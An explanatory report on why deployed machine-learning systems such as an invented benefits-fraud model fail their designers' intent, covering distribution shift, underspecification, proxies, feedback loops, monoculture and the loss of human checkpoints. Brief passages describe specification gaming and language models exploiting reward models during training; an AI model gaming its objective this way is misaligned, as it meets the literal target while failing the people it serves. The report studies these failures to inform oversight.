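# How deployed AI systems depart from their design intent, and how automation removes chances to catch the errors

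## What counts as a failure of design intent, and what a checkpoint is

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples, rather than a set of rules that a programmer writes. Organisations use such models to screen benefit claims, read medical scans, rate job applicants and decide which posts stay online, often replacing work that clerks, doctors or moderators used to do. Sometimes a model passes every test before release and then does something that neither its builders nor its buyers wanted. The harm depends partly on how many decisions rely on the model, and partly on whether anyone can notice a wrong decision and reverse it.

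The running example is an invented benefits office that receives 100,000 claims a year, a small share of them fraudulent. Caseworkers used to read every claim. The office then bought a model that scores each claim for suspected fraud, and the office's payment software now suspends any claim whose score passes a threshold.

### How a model gets from data to decisions

The vendor starts from past claims, each labeled by whether investigators found fraud. It sets some aside and runs a learning algorithm on the rest. The algorithm needs a formula for how badly the model is doing, which *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) calls the objective function. A high value means many wrong predictions, and training makes small changes to the model's internal numbers to lower it.

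The vendor then tests the trained model on the claims it put aside. A good score on this held-out test is evidence that the model has not merely memorised its training examples. But the held-out claims come from the same years and investigators as the training claims, so the score measures performance on claims of that kind. Later claims may differ, which is known as distribution shift.

Deployment begins when the model's outputs affect real claimants, and what happens to them then depends on much more than the model. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) separate the pipeline that turns raw records into inputs, the model that turns inputs into predictions, and the decision policy that turns predictions into actions. In the benefits office, the pipeline is a nightly job that merges payroll and address records, the model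 produces the fraud score, and the policy is the threshold for suspension. Outcomes also depend on the caseworkers who handle the flags and the claimants who fill in the form. If the nightly merge goes wrong, honest people can lose their payments even though the model is unchanged since it passed the test.

Many automated decisions involve no machine learning. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes software that applies rules people have already written, models that copy past human judgements, and models that predict a chosen target. Machine learning has no obvious role in the first kind. Such systems are still evidence about what happens when caseworkers are removed, but not about how models learn.

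### What the designers wanted, and three ways to miss it

Rudner and Toner compare what a designer wants from a system, the simplified objective the designer writes down, and how the system behaves in use. Their example is a robot that should carry a mug across a room without breaking anything. The designer can't write "without breaking anything" as a formula, so they penalise the robot for coming close to objects and for being slow. These penalties may or may not capture what the designer wants. It helps to split behaviour in use into what the model has learned and what the whole system does with it.

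In the benefits example, the intent, the written objective, what the model learned and what the system does in use are four different things. The office wanted to stop payments to people who lie about their circumstances and to leave everyone else alone. The written objective was to predict which claims investigators had marked as fraud. This is a proxy, a measurable stand-in, and it leaves out every fraud that investigators missed. The model might have learned that frequent changes of address go with the fraud label. What the system does in use depends on the address records. If the council renumbers a housing estate, every tenant on it may look like someone who has just moved.

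The objective given to Amazon's experimental résumé screener did not match what the company wanted. According to Rudner and Toner, Amazon wanted to find strong candidates but trained the tool on résumés of people it had hired before, so the tool gave high ratings to applicants who resembled past hires. After several months, engineers discovered that it marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool in practice. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a related problem, specification gaming, which they define as behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare it to a student who copies homework to get the right answers.

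A failure of design intent is a departure from what the designers wanted, wherever it enters. Older engineering usage supports defining it this broadly. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) says that a service fails either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. Without the second condition, a vendor whose system met a flawed specification could deny that it had failed. The paper also distinguishes a failure from the fault that causes it. A fault can lie dormant for a long time, as the link between address changes and fraud does until the council renumbers the estate.

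Design intent is still an awkward standard, because organisations often have several aims and write down few of them. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried three definitions of a working product and found each incomplete. Fitness for intended use is inadequate when the intended use is impossible, as with software meant to detect criminality from a face. A product may meet a vendor's modest performance claims without solving the buyer's problem. Meeting the expectations of everyone with a stake is too broad, because it counts nearly every ethical complaint as a product failure. They instead sorted 283 reported cases by how the product had failed. Design intent is closest to fitness for intended use and shares its weakness. In a real case, one often has to infer the intent from a statute, a tender or what officials said at the time, and the inference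 can be wrong.

The definition excludes crashes and deliberate misuse. A crashed system produces no decisions, so the office notices quickly, whereas the failures covered here produce wrong decisions. An official who runs the fraud score on political opponents is misusing a system that may work exactly as its makers intended. *AI Failures* (Banerjee, 2020) leaves out bad actors for a similar reason. Outsiders who trick a model are harder to classify, and Raji and colleagues do count failure under attack as a failure of the product.

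The hardest case to separate from a failure of design intent is a system that does what its owner wanted but should not have been built. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses an algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which a healthcare system used to choose patients for extra care. The developers had it predict healthcare costs, and it underestimated how much Black patients would benefit. The usual account is that the developers picked a poor proxy for need. But if the healthcare system simply wanted to spend less, cost was the right target and the objection is to the goal. The algorithm's outputs are the same in either case, so its error statistics alone can't show which account is correct.

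### Wrong flags, missed fraud and silent failure

A fraud model can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an honest claim that the model flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent claim that it lets through. The number of each depends on the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent. Suppose the base rate in the benefits office is 2%, and the model flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones.

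| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| All claims | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

The model classifies 94.9% of claims correctly, but a model that never flagged anybody would classify 98% correctly. Of the 6,700 people it flags, about 27% have committed fraud. If the base rate of fraud fell to 1% and nothing else changed, that figure would drop to about 15%. A statement about the model's accuracy is therefore useful only if it specifies which type of error it means and how many honest people the model assesses.

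None of these errors sets off an alarm. Leest and colleagues write that models in use fail "not with crashes, but through wrong decisions". A failure that comes to light only through complaints, audits or harm is a silent failure. Wrongful flags are more likely to come to light than missed frauds, because each of the 4,900 wrongly flagged claimants knows that something is wrong and may complain, while nobody complains about the 200 frauds that went through. Acting on a model's predictions can also hide its mistakes. Practitioners told Leest and colleagues that a model's interventions sometimes prevent the outcome that would have shown whether the prediction was right. If the benefits office investigates only flagged claims, it never learns how many frauds it missed. In its records, a flagged claimant who gives up may look much like a fraudster caught. The detection delay is the time between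 the first wrong decision of a given kind and its discovery, and it can be long for errors like these.

### Checkpoints and where the person stands

A checkpoint is a step at which a person or a separate test can stop or correct a decision, before or after it takes effect. For example, payment software contains a checkpoint if it refuses to suspend more than fifty claims a day without a manager's approval. For human checks, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring and intervening, and intervening requires both understanding when to act and having the power to do so. A clerk who can see flagged claims but cannot release a payment is therefore not a checkpoint.

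People usually oversee an AI system's decisions in one of three ways. They may approve each decision, an arrangement commonly called "human in the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call this person a gate, because no decision is made unless they act. They may instead watch decisions as they happen and step in, which is commonly called "human on the loop" and which Baum and Laux liken to a switch. Or they may review logs and totals afterwards and change how the system treats later cases.

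A gate and a switch differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a gate, a caseworker must sign every suspension, so an unsigned claim continues to be paid. With a switch, payment stops at five o'clock unless the caseworker objects before then. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known ten-level scale of automation treats these arrangements as neighbouring steps, although the person's causal role differs in kind. Whether a review happens before the suspension takes effect matters more than how much time has passed. A weekly review can still protect the claimant if it comes before the suspension, but a review one hour afterwards is too late to prevent it.

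Reviewing totals lets an overseer monitor properties that are hard to judge from a single decision. Gaube and colleagues give the example of group fairness. If the model flags 5% of honest claimants overall but 15% of honest lone parents, each file may look reasonable to the caseworker who opens it, because the disparity appears only across many files.

Being in the right position does not make a person an effective check. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a mandatory signature is a gate "however routine", so a clerk who signs two hundred suspensions an hour without reading them still counts as one. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. *Humanwashing* (2026) adds that when a regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a role, a firm has reason to announce a human in the loop and leave the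 details vague. Many read the rule against decisions "based solely on automated processing" in the EU's data protection regulation as requiring a gate, while Baum and Laux argue that human oversight under the EU's AI Act is a different arrangement, an outside corrector with a real capacity to intervene. It is safer to describe what the person can do than to rely on a label, because the labels are used inconsistently. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), for example, uses "human on the loop" for supervision of low-risk systems, while Baum and Laux define the term by causal role.

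In the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all participants said the current default is a human in the loop who approves each case, and many expected humans to move to supervising instead. One participant, speaking of the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in a system grew. A defence-surveillance case was the exception, because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

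An organisation that removes people from a decision process may also lose checkpoints it never listed. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes software, built on hand-written rules, that decided who qualified for a state-provided caregiver. An assessor correctly recorded that one person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. A caseworker deciding the claim would have seen the absurdity, but the form had no field for explaining the answer. Catching such cases was never a formal step, so a plan for replacing caseworkers may leave it out.

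### Three claims and the evidence for them

This report examines three claims. First, good results on held-out data do not guarantee that a model will behave as intended in use. Second, when one model makes very many decisions, its errors multiply and follow a pattern, whereas the errors of many separate clerks would vary more. Third, automation removes chances to catch errors, either because organisations dismiss the people who checked or because those who remain cannot keep pace. The claims are separable. For example, an office could keep every caseworker and still suffer from the multiplied errors of a single model. The claims also do not imply that machines err more than people. Caseworkers refuse honest claimants too, and any fair comparison must include how often they did so.

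Different kinds of evidence support different claims. Theory can show how a model can pass its test and still fail in use, but not how often this happens. Developers' post-mortems trace single failures to their causes in more detail than any outsider could, but developers choose which ones to publish. Independent researchers can measure a system's error rates, usually without seeing inside it. Official reviews can draw on files and testimony, which makes them the best source on what happened after an organisation removed its checkers. However, they tend to follow scandals, so they can't be used to estimate a typical failure rate.

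Experiments can test whether human checkers catch errors in the first place by comparing the same task with and without a machine's advice, though the conditions are artificial. Assessing the third claim requires including comparisons in which automation did better, since losing a checkpoint does little harm if it caught few errors. Much of the evidence on monitoring comes from practitioners' reports. Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations, recruited through LinkedIn, online communities for machine-learning engineers and their own contacts. A sample like that can show which problems engineers run into, but not what share of organisations has them.

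## Why a model that passes its tests can behave differently in use

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a score on held-out data as a guarantee of average performance on new data from the training distribution, meaning data in which every kind of case turns up as often as it did in training. If the mix of cases changes, the guarantee no longer holds. Even if the mix stays the same, the guarantee covers only the average, and success is measured against whatever the labels record. A model can therefore depart from its design intent in several ways without changing its test score.

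### Distribution shift

Let x stand for the details on a claim form and y for whether the claim is fraudulent. The distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination, and one can split it in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the chance that a claim with certain details is fraudulent, and P(x | y) is how often those details occur among fraudulent or among honest claims. Each of the usual types of shift changes one of these factors.

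In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose the benefits office starts to receive many claims from self-employed people, who were rare in the training data. A model that had learned P(y | x) exactly would still work, but training fits a model most closely where examples are plentiful, and mistakes about rare groups barely affect the test score. If the model wrongly flags one in five honest self-employed claimants, those mistakes add 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate of false flags when the group makes up 1% of honest claimants, as in the test, and 6 points when it makes up 30%.

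The base rate P(y) can also change while fraudulent claims and honest claims each look the same as before. This is often called label shift or prior shift. The model still catches 90% of frauds and flags 5% of honest claims, because those two figures depend only on P(x | y). What changes is how much a flag means. Out of 100,000 claims:

| Base rate of fraud | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
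|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |

A vendor could produce this gap, even if nothing in the world changed, by testing the model on investigators' files, where fraud is common, and selling it to an office that scores every claim. A flag is 18 times as likely for a fraudulent claim as for an honest one (90% divided by 5%), so it multiplies the odds of fraud by 18. Starting odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, but starting odds of 1 to 99 become only 2 to 11. An office that knows its new base rate can correct for the difference by converting that rate to odds and multiplying by 18.

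Finally, the relation P(y | x) may itself change, which many researchers call concept shift. The renumbered housing estate is an example. Suppose that 2,000 claimants change address in a normal year and 200 of them (10%) are committing fraud. The renumbering gives 8,000 more claimants a new address, and about 160 of them (2%) are committing fraud. The share of fraud among claimants with a new address falls to 3.6%, but the model still treats a new address as it did before. The inputs have shifted too, since new addresses are now more common. Real changes often combine several types of shift.

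Testing on later data gives some protection. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers, recommends that if a team trains on data up to 5 January, it should test on data from 6 January onwards. Results will usually be a little worse than on the ordinary held-out set, and a large drop suggests that some of the inputs are sensitive to time. This catches changes that have already begun, but the benefits office couldn't use it to detect the effect of the council renumbering an estate next year.

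### Underspecification

Even if the data stay the same, the vendor may be able to choose from many models that perform about equally well on the test. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with about equally good held-out performance, even when the training data and the type of model are fixed.

The paper begins with a simple epidemic model that has two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D they remain infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the early case counts equally well. But under the standard equations, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% in the first case and under 5% in the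 second. The early data favour neither forecast, so which one the model produces depends on an arbitrary choice, such as the value of D at which the fitting procedure starts.

To find out whether larger models have the same problem, the researchers trained the same model repeatedly and changed only minor details, usually the random seed. This is a number that fixes chance elements of training, such as the model's starting values. After confirming that the resulting models scored alike on the ordinary test, they ran stress tests on them to probe behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out.

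One experiment used 50 identically trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the usual test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Average accuracy ordinarily falls when the inputs shift, but the wider spread is the sign of underspecification, because a shift alone would have lowered each copy's accuracy by about the same amount. A copy's accuracy on the usual images also did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

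Another experiment used BERT, an early language model. The researchers trained five copies from scratch and adapted each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are, varying only the random seed. The 100 resulting models agreed well with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). The stress test measured how much closer a model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The researchers compared these gaps with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was about 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others, so the seed strongly affected how far a model relied on gender. More accurate models had only a weak tendency to rely on it more (the rank correlation was 0.21).

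Seeds can also determine which people a model gets wrong. D'Amour and colleagues retrained a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, then altered the recorded time of day in the test data. Two versions that differed only in their seed each changed some decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different points in a patient's stay.

Underspecification and a conflict between the test and the intended use need different remedies. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks also predicted the label in the test data, so the best-scoring model had to use them, and retraining with a new random seed would not have helped. In an underspecified pipeline, a better model may score just as well, and the developer needs an extra criterion to select it. In a preliminary experiment, a version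 of the kidney model trained without any timestamps did equally well on the held-out data, which fits underspecification.

The size of the effect varied. On photographs of household objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation for ResNet-50 was only 0.2 points. Some of the variation between skin types in a dermatology model could have been sampling noise. The researchers designed or chose the stress tests to expose hidden differences, so their results show that ordinary tests can miss such differences, but not how often the differences harm users. However, they mostly varied only the seed, which they argue understates the range of models a pipeline could return.

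The image networks and BERT are now mainly of historical interest, but work on the problem has continued. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on sets of models that perform equally well but behave differently. Such models can differ in their predictions for individual cases and in the reasons for a prediction, which matters if the benefits office has to explain a suspension. Ganesh and colleagues add that training many versions is expensive, especially for large models. An organisation that buys access to a large language model can hardly retrain it 50 times, so it has to run its own stress tests on the one version it gets.

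### Proxies

A model may also predict its target very well and still fail because the target was wrong. Suppose that taxi drivers and shop workers both claim benefits, and 2% of the claims in each group are fraudulent. Investigators checked half of the drivers' claims but only a tenth of the shop workers', and found all the fraud in the claims they checked. The records then show fraud in 1% of drivers' claims and 0.2% of shop workers'. The label covers only the fraud that investigators found, so its frequency is the rate of fraud multiplied by the rate of checking. A model that predicts this label perfectly will rate drivers as five times as risky as shop workers.

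The held-out test can't reveal the problem, because its labels come from the same investigators as the training data. More data doesn't help either, because it only makes the estimates of 1% and 0.2% more precise. Healthcare costs can misrepresent medical need in a similar way, because they record the care people received.

Google gives an example from its app store. Someone who searches for "bird watching app" might download the game Angry Birds, so ranking the game highly could raise the download rate without giving the person what they were looking for. According to the guide, engineers can't always fix this by giving the model better information. Suppose people who search for "free games" often install gag apps, and a team adds an input that identifies gag apps. If the objective is to maximise installs, ranking those apps highly is not an error, so the new input wouldn't correct it. The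 team would have to change the objective, and Google suggests first paying people to label gag apps so that the team can measure the problem.

A system trained to maximise a proxy is more likely to exploit the proxy's errors than one trained to predict it. Developers of language models often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model until its answers earn high rewards. The reward model only approximates people's judgement, and the adjustment favours any answer that the reward model overrates. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which language models that had moved too far from their starting point earned high rewards but did worse in evaluations of what people preferred. A fraud model that only predicts investigators' labels has no comparable tendency to exploit mistakes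 in the labels, although claimants who learn what it flags may do so.

### Pipeline mismatches and hidden dependencies

An unchanged model can also receive misleading inputs when the training and live pipelines handle data differently. This is one cause of what Google calls training-serving skew, a gap between a model's performance in training and in live use. Suppose the benefits model uses the number of days since a claimant last moved. The vendor calculated this from complete archives and left out anyone without a date. The live system has to score everybody, so a programmer makes it enter zero when the date is missing. The model then treats people who have never moved as if they had moved that day.

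The same software can also look up different values at different times. A model that ranks documents might use the number of comments on each one, and that number may have grown between training and use. Google recommends recording the inputs the live system receives and training on those records. YouTube's home page team switched to this method and saw quality improve significantly.

Trained models are particularly sensitive to such differences because they combine all their inputs. If the distribution of one input changes, the best weights for all the others may change too. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In ordinary software, a programmer can often repair one component and leave the rest alone, and standard tools list which parts of the code depend on which. The paper reported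 that similar tools for data were far less common.

As a result, even correcting an input can do harm. Suppose the payroll feed overstated everyone's income by 10% when the vendor trained the model, so the model adapted to the inflated figures. If the payroll team later fixes the feed without telling anyone, every claimant will appear to have lost one eleventh of their income, and the model may flag this as suspicious. Sculley and colleagues suggest using a frozen copy of such an input until someone has tested the new version, though this means working with older data for a while.

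Other teams may also come to depend on a model's outputs without telling its owners. Sculley and colleagues call these teams undeclared consumers. A housing department might find the fraud scores in a shared database and use them to rank applicants for flats. If the benefits office then rescales the scores and adjusts its threshold to match, its suspensions stay the same, but the housing department starts to reject different people. A test of the fraud model would not include those people.

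Users of language models often depend on a component that another company controls. Bajaj lists unannounced updates by the provider as one way a model can change without any action by the organisation using it. Errors in training software can be equally hard to see. Bajaj documents a case in which a single faulty line in TRL, a widely used library for training language models, replaced values calculated for each word fragment with an average over the whole text. The usual measure of training error kept falling, and a contributor noticed the fault only when comparing the code with the published specification of another model.

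Bajaj also cites a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Bajaj is an independent researcher working from a small collection of incidents, so these cases are better evidence that language models can fail this way than of how often they do.

### Feedback

When an organisation acts on a model's predictions, it can change the outcomes the model is meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions that have this effect performative. Their example is a bank that charges higher interest to customers it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default.

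Suppose 10% of customers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises interest enough to add half a point of actual risk. The bank's first model predicts 10%, and at the resulting interest rates 15% default. After retraining on these results, the model predicts 15%, and defaults rise to 17.5%. Another round raises defaults to 18.75%, and they eventually settle at 20%. The model's predictions then match the outcomes, so further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

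A stable model is not necessarily the best one. It has the lowest error of any model on the data that results from its own use. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. If the bank counts a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, the stable prediction of 20% has an average squared error of 0.16. A prediction of zero risk would bring defaults back down to 10% and have an error of 0.10, although it would underestimate the group's risk. The bank cannot tell from its accuracy figures at the stable point that its own predictions have doubled the default rate.

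Repeated retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the error function is smooth and sufficiently curved, and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond, γ how curved the error function is, and β how quickly its slope can change. In the bank example, ε is 0.5 and γ/β is 1, so each round halves the remaining gap. If the data respond too strongly, retraining can go back and forth forever. A benefits office might concentrate its checks on one district, drive the fraud elsewhere, conclude from the new data that the district is safe, and stop checking there until the fraud returns.

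*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more recent and more optimistic theoretical result. It assumes that part of what the model predicts, such as the intrinsic quality of an item, does not depend on the model. With suitable adjustments to the training objective, repeated retraining then converges towards the direction of that stable part, however strongly the model influences the rest. This helps designers only if the stable part is what they care about. It could also be a bias that doesn't depend on the model, such as investigators' long-standing suspicion of taxi drivers.

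Predictions can also create feedback by influencing which cases people examine, even if they have no effect on behaviour. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police department with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a ball for each crime on record, coloured by area. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

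Suppose the areas are equally criminal, each starts with one ball, and every visit uncovers a crime. One possible sequence is:

| Day | Balls for A and B before the draw | Chance of visiting A | Area visited | Balls for A and B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | A | 2 and 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 2/3 | A | 3 and 1 |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | 3/4 | A | 4 and 1 |

The chance of this sequence is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four, and B is equally likely to have such a run. So after three days, half of all departments would have records in which one area looks four times as criminal as the other. More time doesn't correct the error, because with this starting point the share of balls for A is equally likely to eventually settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

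The result is worse if the areas differ slightly. Ensign and colleagues show that if visits uncover crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the department will in the long run send its officer only to B. If visits were proportional to crime, B would get about 52% of them. Each extra ball for B makes a visit to B more likely, and each visit may add another ball.

Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. For the two districts with the most recorded incidents, a proportionate allocation would have sent 56.7% of police to the first, but the simulation converged on 100%. Adding crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where police go, reduced the error but didn't remove it. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing product, the allocations fluctuated wildly between runs and did not converge on the right proportions.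 These results come from simulations that assume officers and residents record crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues think this assumption favors the software, and they warn that their proposed correction may fail if it is false.

The correction discards some of the discovered crimes. If the officer visits A on 90% of days, the department discards 90% of the crimes found there and only 10% of those found in B. This cancels the effect of visiting A more often. With this correction, the simulated urn converged on the true proportions.

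A short trial before launch may not reveal a feedback loop. Google describes a hypothetical system that ranks apps by how often people clicked on them after the same search. It performs almost identically to the existing system in a comparison, so the team launches it. But new apps have no clicks, so the system never shows them and they never get clicks. Feedback loops can also form between separate systems. Sculley and colleagues mention two investment companies whose trading models each respond to price changes caused by the other. Neither company could discover this loop by testing its own model.

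One remedy is to exempt a random sample of cases from the model's decisions. For a spam filter that blocks 75% of spam, Google suggests letting 1% of all email through unfiltered. The filter would still block at least 74% of spam, and the unfiltered email would provide labels that the filter has not influenced. The benefits office could likewise investigate a random sample of the claims its model does not flag. At a base rate of 2%, 200 of these 93,300 claims are fraudulent. A 1% sample would require 933 investigations and uncover about two frauds, too few to estimate reliably how many the model misses. A sample of 10,000 would uncover about 21, but it would require more investigations than all 6,700 flagged claims.

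## What changes when one model makes very many decisions

An undiscovered fault does more damage when it affects more decisions each day. The number of wrong decisions before someone puts a stop to them is:

wrong decisions = decisions per day × excess error rate × days until the stop

The excess error rate is the share of decisions that go wrong because of the fault, beyond the errors the office would have made anyway. The number of days until the stop is the detection delay plus the time the office needs to correct the process or switch it off.

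Suppose a caseworker misreads a rule and wrongly suspends 5% of the claims she handles. At 20 claims a day, that is one wrong suspension a day. If 60 working days pass before a supervisor corrects her, 60 people have lost their payments. A model with the same fault that handles all of the office's claims, about 400 a day, would wrongly suspend 20 people a day, or 1,200 in 60 days. At a national agency with 40,000 claims a day, the total would be 120,000. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued welfare debts using fixed rules rather than machine learning, brought a similar jump in volume.

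The important factor is how many decisions share the same fault, whether a model or people make them. If every caseworker follows the same mistaken circular, the office also makes 20 wrong suspensions a day. Caseworkers who each misread the rules differently may do as much harm in total, but someone has to find and correct each misreading separately.

High volume can also mean that an error is detected sooner. Suppose one in fifty wrongly suspended people complains, and a manager investigates after ten complaints about the same problem. About 500 people will lose their payments before the investigation starts, whether that takes the caseworker 500 working days or the model 25. Volume still matters after that, because each day the error continues, the caseworker wrongly suspends one more person and the model 20 more. If the office relies on an annual audit instead, the harm grows in proportion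 to volume.

The excess error rate can be negative, since a model may make fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did. It can be negative overall but positive for one group, such as self-employed claimants.

### Shared and scattered errors

The formula gives the number of wrong decisions but not how they are distributed among people. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a qualified applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and therefore make the same mistakes, the chance is 20%. In both cases, a qualified applicant receives two wrong rejections on average.

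Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same model, and some extend it to models that share parts, such as training data. Systemic rejection occurs when every decision-maker a person applies to turns that person down. If errors are independent, about 89% of qualified applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but nearly all of them get an offer somewhere. If the decision-makers share a model, 80% are never wrongly rejected and the other 20% get no offers. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* that going from no acceptances to one usually matters much more to a person than going from one to two.

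Human employers' errors are not fully independent either. Suppose 10% of qualified applicants have unusual career histories, and each employer wrongly rejects 80% of them but only 13.3% of everyone else. The overall rate is still 20%, and given an applicant's history, each employer decides independently. About 1.1% of qualified applicants are then rejected by every employer, roughly 100,000 times as many as if errors were fully independent. A shared prejudice is enough to produce this, though prejudice varies between firms. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Kline and colleagues in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions.

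### Why a better shared ranking can lead to worse hires

Monoculture can also hurt employers, even if the shared model is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The human evaluators make independent mistakes, whereas the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

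For example, let three candidates be worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In a standard model of noisy rankings, the Mallows model, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Suppose each such pair halves the probability of a human evaluator's ranking and multiplies the probability of the algorithm's ranking by 0.46. The human evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The expected value of a firm's hire is:

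| | Rival uses a human evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both choose it. Each firm's hire is then worth 1.236 on average, compared with 1.241 if both had kept their human evaluators. The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms use the same ranking, the firm that hires second always has to take the algorithm's runner-up, who is worth 1.00 on average. With two human evaluators, the second firm's evaluator judges the remaining candidates independently, and its hire is worth 1.05 on average. The algorithm raises the average value of the first hire only from 1.43 to 1.47, which is too little to offset this loss.

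Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect, provided two conditions hold. One concerns two independent rankings of equal accuracy, π and σ, that disagree about who is best. The top candidate in π must still be worth more on average than the second candidate in π:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

This makes using a fresh ranking more useful to the firm hiring second than taking the next name on the old one. The other condition is that the second firm does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate available.

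The proof starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. If a firm's rival uses this algorithm, the firm does better with its own human evaluator, because a separate ranking is worth more than the one its rival is using. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the firm is indifferent between the two. At that point, if both firms use the algorithm, each does only as well as it would by using a human evaluator against a rival with the algorithm. That is worse than when both use human evaluators, so both firms would be better off if neither used the algorithm. A slight further improvement makes both firms strictly prefer the algorithm, but most of the loss remains.

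The conditions hold for every set of candidates under the Mallows model, but not under all models of ranking errors. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a well-known alternative, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another example with 15 candidates, the second firm does better with the shared ranking than with an equally accurate independent one. The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are also small, at about 4% in one example with two firms and less than 1% in another with three. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the human evaluators, sharing it improves the hires. The result shows that monoculture can do harm without a sudden shock, but gives little reason to expect a large loss.

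### How often different models fail the same people

Organisations rarely all use the same model, so it matters how much the errors of different models overlap. Bommasani and colleagues call this overlap outcome homogenization. They measure it by dividing the observed rate at which all models fail the same person by the rate expected if their failures were independent. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers and their errors are independent, both would refuse the same 1%. If both refuse the same 5%, the ratio is 5.

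The ratio depends on the models' error rates, so a high ratio does not by itself mean that many people are excluded. Two identical models that each fail 20% of people have a ratio of 5, while two identical models that each fail 1% have a ratio of 100, even though the second pair fails far fewer people.

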